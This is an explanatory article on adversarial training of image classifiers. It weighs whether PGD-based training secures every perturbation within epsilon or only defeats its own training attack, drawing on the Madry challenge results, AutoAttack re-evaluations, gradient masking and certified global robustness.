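# Does adversarial training produce a globally robust model, or one robust only to its own training attacks up to epsilon?

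## What adversarial training does and what robust can mean

Adversarial training is a method of making a machine-learning model harder to fool by training it on inputs altered by an attack. An attack is an algorithm that looks for small changes to an input that make the model fail. After the model learns from the altered inputs, the attack runs again on the updated model. The method was developed mainly for image classifiers, which take in an image as a list of numbers and return a label, and most of the evidence about it still comes from them.

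An adversarially trained classifier withstands attacks that defeat an ordinary one. Researchers disagree about whether this protection covers only the attack used in training, every change up to the size limit used in training, or small changes in general. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly due to the word "robust", which people use for claims of very different strength.

### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

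The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a change too faint for a person to notice could switch a neural network's prediction. The altered images also tended to fool other networks, even ones trained on different data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image network, gave to a photograph by shifting each input value by 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record on that network's scale.

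Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect as the sum of many small changes. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adding the results. An attacker who moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. No single input moves by more than $\epsilon$, but the effect on the score grows with the number of inputs, and an image has thousands of them. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

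A definition of robustness is precise only if it specifies the perturbation set, or threat model, which is the set $S$ of changes $\delta$ that the attacker may add to an input. Usually $S$ contains every $\delta$ whose size, measured by a chosen norm, is at most epsilon. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single number in the input, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

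The choice of norm determines which perturbations a limit allows. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers, which can be scaled to run from 0 to 1. Changing every number by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L-infinity size of about 0.03, an L2 size of about 1.7 and an L1 size of about 96. Changing only one number, from 0 to 1, produces a perturbation of size 1 in all three norms. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 therefore allows the faint change to every number but excludes the large change to one, while an L1 limit of 1 allows the large change and excludes the faint one.

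Researchers normally set epsilon low enough that a person would still give the perturbed image its original label. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, used L-infinity limits of 0.3 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 4/255 on CIFAR-10. These limits are conventions, and they don't cover every change that preserves the label. For example, rotating a photograph by a few degrees doesn't change its subject, but no small L-infinity ball around the original contains the rotated image. Tsipras and colleagues therefore say that the right set of perturbations depends on the domain.

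### The min-max objective and one step of training

Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ small, where $x$ is an input, $y$ its label and the loss a measure of how badly the model does. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside the average. The form comes from robust optimization, a field that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald:

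$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization is an attack that finds the allowed perturbation with the highest loss for a given example. The outer minimization is training, which adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average of these worst-case losses over the data distribution $D$. If training brought this average close to zero, the model would withstand practically every attack within $S$, because the loss would be small at the worst allowed perturbation and therefore at all the others.

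For a large network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly in reasonable time, so training uses an approximation. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from the paper by Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each input number, the direction in which a tiny change raises the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign and moves every number by the full epsilon in one step. On a linear classifier with labels $-1$ and $+1$ and score $w^\top x + b$, this reduces the margin $y(w^\top x + b)$ by $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$, epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the most any L-infinity perturbation within epsilon can do. On a neural network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so a single long step can miss the worst point. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural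 Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as designed for speed rather than for finding the best possible attack.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps instead:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ returns the point to the allowed region after each step. For the L-infinity norm, the projection clips each pixel value to within epsilon of its original value. Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST with epsilon at 0.3. On CIFAR-10 they took 7 steps of 2 with epsilon at 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. In both cases the steps add up to more than epsilon, so the search can start at the original image, reach the edge of the region and continue along it.

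Each step of adversarial training with PGD uses a small batch of training examples. While the parameters $\theta$ are held fixed, PGD starts from a random point in the allowed region around each example and produces a final point $x'$. The training step then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ at the points $x'$, using the original labels, and moves $\theta$ a little way against it. The altered inputs are discarded, and PGD attacks the next batch using the new parameters, unlike training on a fixed set of adversarial images added to the training set. Each of the $N$ attack steps needs its own gradient, so training typically takes about $N$ times as long as ordinary training, according to *Fast is better than free* (2020).

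Training on attacked inputs does not obviously lower the min-max objective, because the worst perturbation changes whenever $\theta$ does. Danskin's theorem says that if the loss is smooth and the attack finds a true maximum, the gradient at that maximum gives a direction of descent for the objective. Neither condition holds for these networks, because their loss has kinks and the attacks only approximate the maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on their experiments, in which the loss on attacked inputs fell steadily during training.

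Goodfellow and colleagues describe the procedure as a heuristic labeller that copies labels from nearby points. "Still using the original labels" therefore also assumes that nothing within epsilon of $x$ truly belongs to another class.

### Four claims about robustness

In the weakest sense, a model is "robust" if it correctly labels the examples produced by running its training attack again on the finished model. Goodfellow and colleagues' early results show this kind of robustness. FGSM examples built from test images fooled their MNIST network 89.4% of the time before adversarial training and 17.9% of the time afterwards. Control networks trained on random noise of the same maximum size still failed on 86% to 90% of FGSM examples, because the effects of random pixel changes mostly cancel out when the network adds them together. The improvement therefore depended on searching for harmful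 perturbations. But these results all use FGSM, and another attack might find a harmful perturbation within the same size limit.

A model is robust within epsilon on its training examples if, for every training pair $(x_i, y_i)$ and every $\delta$ in $S$, it returns $y_i$ on $x_i + \delta$, whether or not any known attack finds that $\delta$. A low training loss does not establish this, because the loss at the point the attack returns may be lower than the true maximum in the region. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, therefore describe adversarial training as minimizing a lower bound on the worst-case loss, with no guarantee about the bad perturbations that the attack missed.

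Any two training examples with different labels must also be more than $2\epsilon$ apart. Otherwise, the point halfway between them belongs to both regions and would need both labels.

Users care about inputs that were not in the training set, and the usual measure of robustness on these is robust accuracy. Brau and colleagues define it as the probability that the model labels a fresh example correctly and that no perturbation of size epsilon or less changes that label. When epsilon is zero, this is ordinary accuracy. Both conditions are necessary because a model can mislabel an input and give the same wrong label to every perturbation of it within epsilon. A model could also be perfectly robust around its training examples and still have poor robust accuracy, because that robustness may not carry over to new examples.

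The most ambitious claim is robustness to every small change that leaves the true label alone. Here the attacker is no longer confined to one norm and one epsilon. What matters is whether the altered input still is what it was, so a judgement about truth has to enter the definition. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature by what people compare the new prediction $h(x')$ with:

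- the old prediction $h(x)$ ("prediction change");
- the true label of the original input, $c(x)$ ("corrupted instance");
- the true label of the altered input, $c(x')$ ("error region").

The three agree if the model was already right and no allowed perturbation changes the truth. Otherwise they can differ greatly. Diochnos and colleagues worked this out for rules that read a string of random bits and answer "yes" only when every bit on a list is 1. Suppose the learned rule lists 50 bits and the true rule only 4. An attacker must flip 25 bits on average to change the learned rule's answer, which makes the rule look very robust. Yet at most five flips are enough to make it wrong, because setting the four bits that matter to 1 changes the true answer to "yes" while the learned rule still answers "no". Inputs whose true label has changed while the prediction has not are called invariance-based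 adversarial examples.

The claim about label-preserving changes is stronger than robust accuracy only while epsilon is small enough. Once the epsilon ball contains inputs that truly belong to another class, a model that predicts the same class over the whole ball gets those inputs wrong. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition for such cases. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) observes that this definition is hard to apply because true labels for the perturbed inputs are usually unavailable. Researchers therefore fix an epsilon that seems safe and compare the model's predictions with the original label.

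### Global robustness and the boundary problem

A model is locally robust at a point $x$ if its prediction is the same at every point within epsilon of $x$. No useful classifier can be locally robust everywhere, though that seems the natural definition of global robustness.

On a connected input space, only a model that gives every input the same label can be robust everywhere. Any other model has a decision boundary, and the points beside it are not robust. For example, if a model labels one input "cat" and another input at distance 10 "dog", and epsilon is 0.5, the straight line between them can be divided into 20 steps of 0.5. The label must change during at least one step, so the two ends of that step are within epsilon of each other but have different labels. The same argument works for any epsilon above zero, given enough steps.

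Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, repaired the definition by giving the model a way to decline. They add a label $\bot$, for abstaining, and call a model $F$ $\epsilon$-globally-robust if for all inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$

$$\lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x_1) = \bot \ \text{ or }\ F(x_2) = \bot \ \text{ or }\ F(x_1) = F(x_2).$$

The model may never give two nearby inputs different class labels, though it may abstain on either one. It must therefore abstain in a strip at least epsilon wide between the inputs it labels as cats and those it labels as dogs.

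Any classifier can be made to meet this definition by having it abstain on every input that lacks a certificate, which is a proof that the classifier is locally robust at that input with radius $\epsilon/2$. If two inputs within $\epsilon$ of each other received different labels, their midpoint would be within $\epsilon/2$ of both, so the original classifier would have to give the midpoint both labels, which is impossible.

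Leino and colleagues built the certificate into the network using its Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast a score can change as the input moves. The network answers only if the top score leads by more than any other score could make up within the given radius. On MNIST, it classified 63% of test digits correctly and with a certificate at an L2 radius of 1.58. *LipNeXt* (2026) has since scaled certified networks of this family to the billion-parameter range on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. However, the code that computes the certificate can still have bugs. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues formally checked the reference code and found serious flaws. In one demonstration, the program certified a model on 98.42% of the MNIST test set at the same radius, although adversarial examples existed well inside it.

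Other researchers use confidence in place of an abstain label. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) requires that whenever the model's confidence in an input exceeds a threshold, all inputs within epsilon receive the same label. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) computes the lowest such threshold for a given network, defining confidence as the gap between the top two scores. The confidence rule is slightly stricter than abstention. A model fails it by confidently labeling one input "cat" and labeling another within epsilon "dog" with low confidence, whereas a model that abstained on the second input would pass.

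All these definitions are global only in that they cover every possible input, including meaningless noise. They still use a fixed perturbation set, and they don't require correct predictions, so a model that abstains on every input or is consistently wrong can satisfy them.

Adversarial training by itself provides no abstain label or certificate, and its objective covers only the neighbourhoods of the data. So a plain adversarially trained classifier with two or more labels is never globally robust in the strict sense. With a certifier attached, it is always globally robust, and the useful measure is then the share of ordinary inputs it still answers correctly. That share depends on how often the model is locally robust at real examples and how often the certifier can prove it.

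### A worked example

Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial classification problem simple enough to solve by hand. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability 0.95 and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. Let $d$ be 10,000 and $\eta$ be 0.03.

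The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the sum of the weak features has mean $300y$ and standard deviation 100, so its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations. A classifier that predicts the sign of this sum is right about 99.9% of the time, well above the accuracy of the strong feature.

An attacker can now shift every feature by up to 0.06 in the L-infinity norm. A shift of 0.06 in one feature is hardly detectable against noise with a standard deviation of 1. But 10,000 such shifts against the label move the sum by 600, from a mean of $300y$ to $-300y$, and accuracy drops to about 0.1%. The strong feature is either $+1$ or $-1$, so no shift smaller than 1 can change its sign.

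| L-infinity epsilon | Robust accuracy, sum of weak features | Robust accuracy, strong feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.1% | 95% |

The weak features remain the better choice until epsilon reaches about 0.014. Which classifier counts as more robust therefore depends on epsilon and on the norm, since an L1 limit can reverse the ranking.

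Combining the two kinds of feature better does not help much. At an epsilon of 0.06, the attacker can give the weak features exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label, and so can use a classifier's reliance on them to cause errors. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy on this problem has at most 19% robust accuracy at that epsilon. In the proof, a prediction on a shifted input is correct if it matches the label the input had before the shift. Diochnos and colleagues cite the result as a case where correctness and robustness conflict under the corrupted-instance definition. Under their error-region definition, a classifier that always matches the truth has no adversarial risk.

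In this setting, the worst L-infinity attack on a linear classifier subtracts epsilon times the absolute weight from each feature's contribution to the margin. A weak feature with positive weight $w$ therefore contributes $w(0.03 - \epsilon)$ on average. At an epsilon of 0.06 this is negative, so reducing the weight to zero lowers the training objective. Tsipras and colleagues show that adversarial training does reduce the weights on all the weak features to zero, leaving a classifier that uses only the strong feature. Although it was trained against shifts of 0.06, this classifier keeps its 95% accuracy against L-infinity shifts of any size below 1.

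## The view that it secures every perturbation within epsilon

The linear classifier in the worked example could learn to withstand every allowed shift because its worst attack has a simple formula. Deep networks have no such formula, but Mądry and colleagues argue that training with PGD comes close to the same result, so that a trained network also resists attacks within epsilon that were not used in training.

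### Why a small worst-case loss stops every attack

Many earlier defences were designed to stop one particular attack, and a different attack could get round them. Mądry and colleagues started from the guarantee they wanted and derived a training method from it. Their min-max objective has this guarantee built in. If the worst-case loss is small, every allowed perturbation fails, no matter who designed the attack or whether the attacker knows the network's parameters.

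How small is small enough depends on the loss function. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the true label. When a model mislabels an input, some other label has at least as much probability as the true one, so $p$ is at most 1/2 and the loss is at least $\log 2$, or about 0.69. An example whose worst-case loss is below 0.69 is therefore safe from every allowed perturbation. The average gives a bound too. If the average worst-case loss is $\rho$, then

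$$\text{share of examples with a harmful perturbation} \;\le\; \frac{\rho}{\log 2},$$

because each of those examples adds at least $\log 2$ to the total. With $\rho$ at 0.07, at most about one example in ten is open to attack.

The bound requires the true maximum of the loss within epsilon, but training lowers the loss only at the point where PGD stops. The case for adversarial training therefore depends on how close PGD comes to the worst perturbation.

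### How close PGD comes to the worst case

A deep network's loss has many local maxima as a function of $\delta$, so gradient ascent can stop at a low one. Other researchers had judged the maximization intractable and replaced the loss with a linear approximation, which leads to FGSM. Mądry and colleagues tested whether the maximization is intractable by running PGD on the same image from many random starting points, against both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

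In one experiment, they ran PGD 20 times per image, for 100 steps per run. The loss rose similarly in every run and soon levelled off, and the final values were close together, especially on CIFAR-10. On one CIFAR-10 image, the runs against the ordinary network reached losses in the tens, while those against the adversarially trained network stayed at roughly 0.2 to 0.3. A loss below 0.69 means the network gives the correct label a probability above one half, so none of the 20 runs changed the adversarially trained network's label.

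They then took five images from each dataset and started PGD from 100,000 random points around each one. The final losses again fell in a narrow range, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that PGD can't reach a much worse perturbation from a fair share of starting points. If one start in 10,000 led to such a perturbation, 100,000 starts would almost certainly find it, but if only one in ten million did, they would have a 99% chance of missing it.

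The agreement is meaningful because the runs reached different maxima. These were about as far apart as random points in the region, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss was highest at the ends and lower in the middle, but it stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some of the harmful perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so a single step along that gradient could not reach them.

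Mądry and colleagues compare this with the common belief that neural networks can be trained because the many local minima of the training loss are about equally deep, so it hardly matters which one training reaches. If the local maxima of the attack problem are about equally high, it also hardly matters which one PGD reaches.

### The conjecture about gradient attacks

Based on these experiments, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will not find much higher maxima than PGD does. A network robust to PGD would then be robust to all such attacks, which they call first-order attacks. Most optimization in machine learning is first-order, so this robustness would cover nearly every attack then in use. They expected attackers with less information, such as those who can only query the network's outputs, to do even worse.

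They accept that isolated maxima with much higher loss may exist, but reply that gradient methods would have great trouble finding them. They compare this to cryptography, where a scheme counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time can break it. This is weaker than the security described by the min-max objective, because a small worst-case loss means that no harmful perturbation exists, whereas the conjecture is only that gradient methods will not find one. Someone who found an isolated maximum by other means would break the network without refuting the conjecture.

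### Why the network has to be large

Even a perfect inner search does not make a network robust if the network cannot reach a low loss. Mądry and colleagues illustrate this with two classes of points on a plane. A straight line may separate the points but cut through the squares that represent the L-infinity regions around them. A boundary that avoids every square has to bend much more, and a small network may be unable to represent it.

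The smallest MNIST network had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and each larger network was double the size of the one before. Small networks trained on PGD examples ended up giving every digit the same label, although ordinary training on the same architecture produced an accurate classifier. As the networks grew, the loss on PGD examples fell.

A CIFAR-10 experiment compared a ResNet, a standard type of image network, with a version ten times as wide. Both were trained on PGD examples at an epsilon of 8/255.

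| | Standard width | Ten times wider |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered test images | 79.4% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy under 20-step PGD | 43.7% | 45.8% |
| Average loss on PGD examples in training | 1.11 | 0.0218 |

The last row is the most favourable to their argument. If PGD had found the true worst cases, an average loss of 0.0218 would mean that at most about 3% of the training images still had a harmful perturbation. But 20-step PGD made the wider network misclassify more than half of the test images. The extra capacity cut the training loss by a factor of about 50 but raised robust accuracy on test images by only two percentage points.

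### The original results

The best MNIST network labelled 98.8% of unaltered test digits correctly. Under the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried, 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts at an epsilon of 0.3, it labelled 89.3% correctly. The wide CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Under the same attack, the wide network had 3.5% accuracy after ordinary training and 0% after training on FGSM examples.

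Consistent with the conjecture, attacks of other designs did no better than PGD. One replaced cross-entropy with a loss from Carlini and Wagner that compares the correct label's score with the highest score among the wrong labels. Accuracy under this attack was 94.0% on MNIST, compared with 93.2% under PGD with the same number of steps, and 46.8% on CIFAR-10. Adversarial images built on a different network reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained one much less, never below 95.4% on MNIST or 64.2% on CIFAR-10.

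Running PGD for more steps or with more restarts lowered accuracy further. On MNIST, accuracy under 40-step PGD was 93.2% with a single start and 90.4% with 20 restarts, so for nearly 3% of digits a single run missed a harmful perturbation that another run found. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 50.0% under the 7-step PGD used in training, about four points higher than under 20-step PGD. Final losses may be similar across runs, but a small difference in loss can be enough to change the predicted label.

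Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory" and expected larger networks to improve it. In April 2026 the public ranking RobustBench placed their CIFAR-10 network 79th of 99. The top network, also adversarially trained, had 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.71% under attack at the same epsilon. It is far larger than theirs, but its training also used 300 million synthetic images, so the improvement can't be attributed to size alone.

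### Later attacks on the released networks

The group published trained networks and invited researchers to attack them, to see whether others could do better. MadryLab's *mnist challenge* (2017) and *cifar10 challenge* (2017) at first kept the networks' parameters secret. While they were secret, the best attack on MNIST reduced accuracy to 92.76%. On CIFAR-10, no outside attack beat the organizers' own, which reduced accuracy to 63.39%. The organizers then released the parameters, which let attackers compute gradients directly.

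Two groups re-tested both networks thoroughly. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019), Gowal, Uesato and colleagues tuned ordinary PGD and compared it with a version that targets each wrong label in turn. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. The table gives the accuracy remaining after each attack.

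| Attack | MNIST, epsilon 0.3 | CIFAR-10, epsilon 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.53% | 87.14% |
| FGSM | 96.36% | 55.55% |
| PGD, one run | 92.52% | 47.04% |
| PGD with restarts (50 on MNIST, 10 on CIFAR-10) | 89.62% | 45.21% |
| PGD as tuned by Gowal and colleagues | 88.21% | 44.51% |
| AutoAttack | 88.50% | 44.04% |
| Lowest result | 88.00% | 44.03% |

The lowest MNIST figure dates from August 2021, eight months before MadryLab stopped taking submissions. The lowest CIFAR-10 figure comes from Gowal and colleagues' attack, which targets each label in turn. Over nearly four years, attacks reduced the number of test digits the MNIST network classified correctly by 162 out of 10,000, measured against the best PGD result at the start. For the CIFAR-10 network, the drop was 301 images, measured against a single run of PGD.

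PGD caused most of that loss. On CIFAR-10, better tuning and more restarts account for about 2.5 of the 3 percentage points, and the change of target accounts for the remaining half point. On MNIST, tuned PGD came within 21 images of the lowest reported result. So the conjecture has held up well for these two networks, although PGD needed a great deal of computation. The tuned MNIST attack could take 1,000 steps from each of 1,800 starting points, whereas training used 40 steps from one.

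The evidence behind the conjecture has held up less well. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum against both networks for 1,000 steps, using seven fixed step sizes. At every step size, the loss tended to level off below the value reached by their own variant, which shortens its steps when progress stalls. A plateau is therefore weak evidence that an attack has found the maximum loss.

Gowal and colleagues give a simple example of how PGD can miss a harmful perturbation. Suppose the input is a single number with true label A. Moving it left eventually makes the model predict C, while moving it right raises the score of B but never quite enough to overtake A. PGD normally raises the score of whichever wrong label currently scores highest. If it starts on the right, it moves further right to increase B's score, reaches the edge of the allowed region and fails, although a harmful perturbation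 lies on the left. With two random starts, PGD succeeds 75% of the time, while an attack that targets B and then C always succeeds.

Their attack helped on CIFAR-10, where the trained network behaves almost linearly around each image, much as in this example. On MNIST, extra restarts helped more, because that network is far from linear. Mądry and colleagues had found that the first layer of their MNIST networks learned to set pixels below certain values to zero. A small change to such a pixel doesn't affect the output, so an attacker can't tell from the gradient what a larger change would do.

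This may be why Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, did best on MNIST. It tries random changes and keeps those that help. Alone it reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while AutoAttack's best gradient attack reduced it only to 90.57%. Mądry and colleagues had expected attacks without gradients to be weaker, but on MNIST, with ordinary amounts of computing, they were not. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack was much weaker than the gradient attacks, leaving accuracy at 53.10%.

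### What a small drop is worth

An attack can fail because no harmful perturbation exists or because the network's gradients do not lead the attack to one. The second case is called gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of those completely and one partly. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the other two. Their attacks left it with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which did not contradict the original claims.

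*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) disputes that verdict. One warning sign of masking is a one-step attack that outperforms a multi-step attack, since the multi-step search has probably got stuck. In the paper's experiment, FGSM's examples landed midway between the classes, while PGD's stayed closer to the data they started from. The released networks show the reverse pattern, with much higher accuracy under FGSM than under PGD for both networks in the table. Another warning sign is a gradient-free attack that outperforms gradient attacks, which the MNIST network does show. Some masking on MNIST is therefore likely, though persistent PGD largely overcame it. There is little sign of masking on CIFAR-10.

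The small drop is also informative because other defences did much worse on the same test. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. Accuracy fell more than 10 points below the published figure for 13 of them and more than 30 points for eight. One CIFAR-10 defence went from a reported 31.4% to zero. Several of the networks with the largest drops were trained with variants of adversarial training, including one that fell from 60.6% to 36.64%. The good record of training with a strong PGD attack therefore does not extend to every method called adversarial training.

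It also doesn't show that PGD is a reliable test for other networks. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) concludes that no single loss is reliable enough on its own. On one CIFAR-10 network, from a paper on fast adversarial training, PGD left 46.62% accuracy with the best single loss and 44.50% when it switched between losses during the run. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) say that researchers have tried so many attacks on Mądry's networks that some attacks may by now be fitted to them. That makes the figures for those two networks more trustworthy, but it is weaker evidence about networks that have had less attention.

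The estimate of how many images are vulnerable has stayed stable since 2017, but that also doesn't mean the network is secure. On CIFAR-10, attacks change the prediction on about half of the images that the released network labels correctly.

Even for the images that have survived every attack, nobody has shown that no harmful perturbation exists. Each attack gives an upper limit on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no known method does it in reasonable time for every such network. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an exact search for the closest adversarial example to each input, using Reluplex, a program that proves properties of neural networks. The search ran out of time on some inputs, even though the network, trained by Mądry's method, was small.

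Some networks have a proven lower limit on robust accuracy because their designers trained them to be easy to certify. One such MNIST network has a certified accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy at an epsilon of 0.3 lies between those figures. A similar CIFAR-10 network has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, but it labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. For the networks of Mądry and colleagues, attacks show that robust accuracy is at most 88.00% on MNIST and 44.03% on CIFAR-10, but these attacks don't establish a lower limit.

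## The view that it only defeats its own training attack

Adversarial training adjusts parameters that determine both how robust the network is and how well the attack on it works. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) argued in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that training can therefore reach a low loss by weakening its own attack, and they found signs of this in large image networks.

### How training can weaken its own attack

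The argument is simplest for training with a single-step attack such as FGSM. Such training replaces the inner maximum of the min-max objective with the loss at the one point that FGSM returns:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y)\big]$$

For a sufficiently flexible network, this objective has at least two very different global minima. At the robust minimum, no allowed perturbation causes a high loss, so FGSM can't find one:

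$$L(\theta, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y) \;\approx\; \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; 0$$

At the degenerate minimum, FGSM returns a point with low loss although a much worse point lies within epsilon:

$$L(\theta, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The training loss can be equally low at both, so the objective itself gives no reason to prefer the robust one.

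A linear classifier has no degenerate minimum, because FGSM finds its worst case exactly. A deep network can have a sharply curved loss near each training image, so the gradient there gives little information about where the loss is high. This curvature is one cause of gradient masking.

Tramèr and colleagues compare the result to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designer did not intend.

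### The evidence from ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio adversarially trained Inception v3, a large image network, on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 16/256. The training attack took one step towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. The trained network resisted single-step attacks but not multi-step ones. Multi-step perturbations built on one network rarely worked on another, so the researchers concluded that the trained network should also resist attackers who could not see its parameters.

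Tramèr and colleagues compared this network with an ordinary Inception v3. They could not compute the true maximum loss, so they approximated it with the loss reached by a multi-step attack.

| | Ordinary training | Single-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step attack's loss, as a share of the multi-step attack's | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine similarity of the two attacks' perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
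| Error on unaltered images | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Error under the single-step attack | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Error under single-step perturbations built on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Error under two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Error under a random step, then a gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

Adversarial training made the single-step attack a much poorer approximation of the multi-step one. The gradients pointed in directions that were unhelpful to the single-step attack. A flat loss does not explain the change, because the average gradient was larger after adversarial training (0.17) than after ordinary training (0.10).

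The adversarially trained network's error rate is 43 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's under the single-step attack used in training, but only 7.5 points lower under perturbations computed on Inception v4. Perturbations computed without access to the trained network therefore caused more errors than those computed from its gradient.

The attack in the last row gives the most direct evidence of masking. It moves every pixel up or down at random by half of epsilon, then computes a gradient for the other half. It did worse than two gradient steps on the ordinary network, as expected, but better on the adversarially trained one, where a random first step was therefore more useful than one along the gradient.

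The weak perturbations were also weak against other networks. Perturbations built on the adversarially trained network caused 31.1% error on an ordinary Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for those built on the ordinary Inception v3. If the adversarially trained network had only learned to recognise strong perturbations, perturbations built on it should have remained as effective against Inception v4.

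Even so, the adversarially trained network made fewer errors than the ordinary one under every attack in the table. It had become more robust, but by much less than the results against its training attack suggested.

### Label leaking

Mądry and colleagues found a more extreme case on CIFAR-10. After FGSM training at an epsilon of 8/255, their wide network correctly classified 90.3% of unaltered test images, 95.1% under FGSM and none under PGD. Its average loss on FGSM examples in training was 0.0056. If FGSM had found the true worst cases, a loss that low would mean that at most 0.8% of the training images had a harmful perturbation.

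Oddly, accuracy was higher on attacked images than on unaltered ones. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to label leaking, an effect that Kurakin and colleagues had described. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and a single step produces such a restricted set of perturbations that the network can learn to recognise them and use them as clues to the label.

Computing the attack from the network's predicted label prevents label leaking, because the true label never enters the perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues did this on MNIST and still found masking. In one convolutional network, FGSM's loss fell from 17% of the multi-step attack's loss before adversarial training to 0% afterwards. The ImageNet attack did not use the true label either. Label leaking can therefore explain why accuracy rises under attack, but masking also happens without it.

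### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training often works for a while and then fails suddenly. Accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero, often within a single pass through the training data, while accuracy under FGSM rises. *Fast is better than free* identified this failure, which is now called catastrophic overfitting. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tracked how the loss around a training image changes during the failure.

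Early in training, the loss is close to linear between the original image and the point FGSM reaches, and the network is about equally accurate under FGSM and PGD. A few updates before the collapse, the decision boundary starts to bend around these two points. The network still classifies the region between them correctly, but the loss there is rising. With further updates, it begins to misclassify that region. PGD reaches the region because it moves in small steps, while FGSM takes one large step past it to a point where the loss is low.

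For example, suppose the loss along FGSM's direction is 0.1 at the original image, 3 halfway to epsilon and 0.05 at epsilon. FGSM returns the point at epsilon, where the loss is even lower than at the original image, so training has almost nothing to correct. Teymourian and colleagues argue that training on such examples distorts the loss further, which would explain why most single-step methods don't recover.

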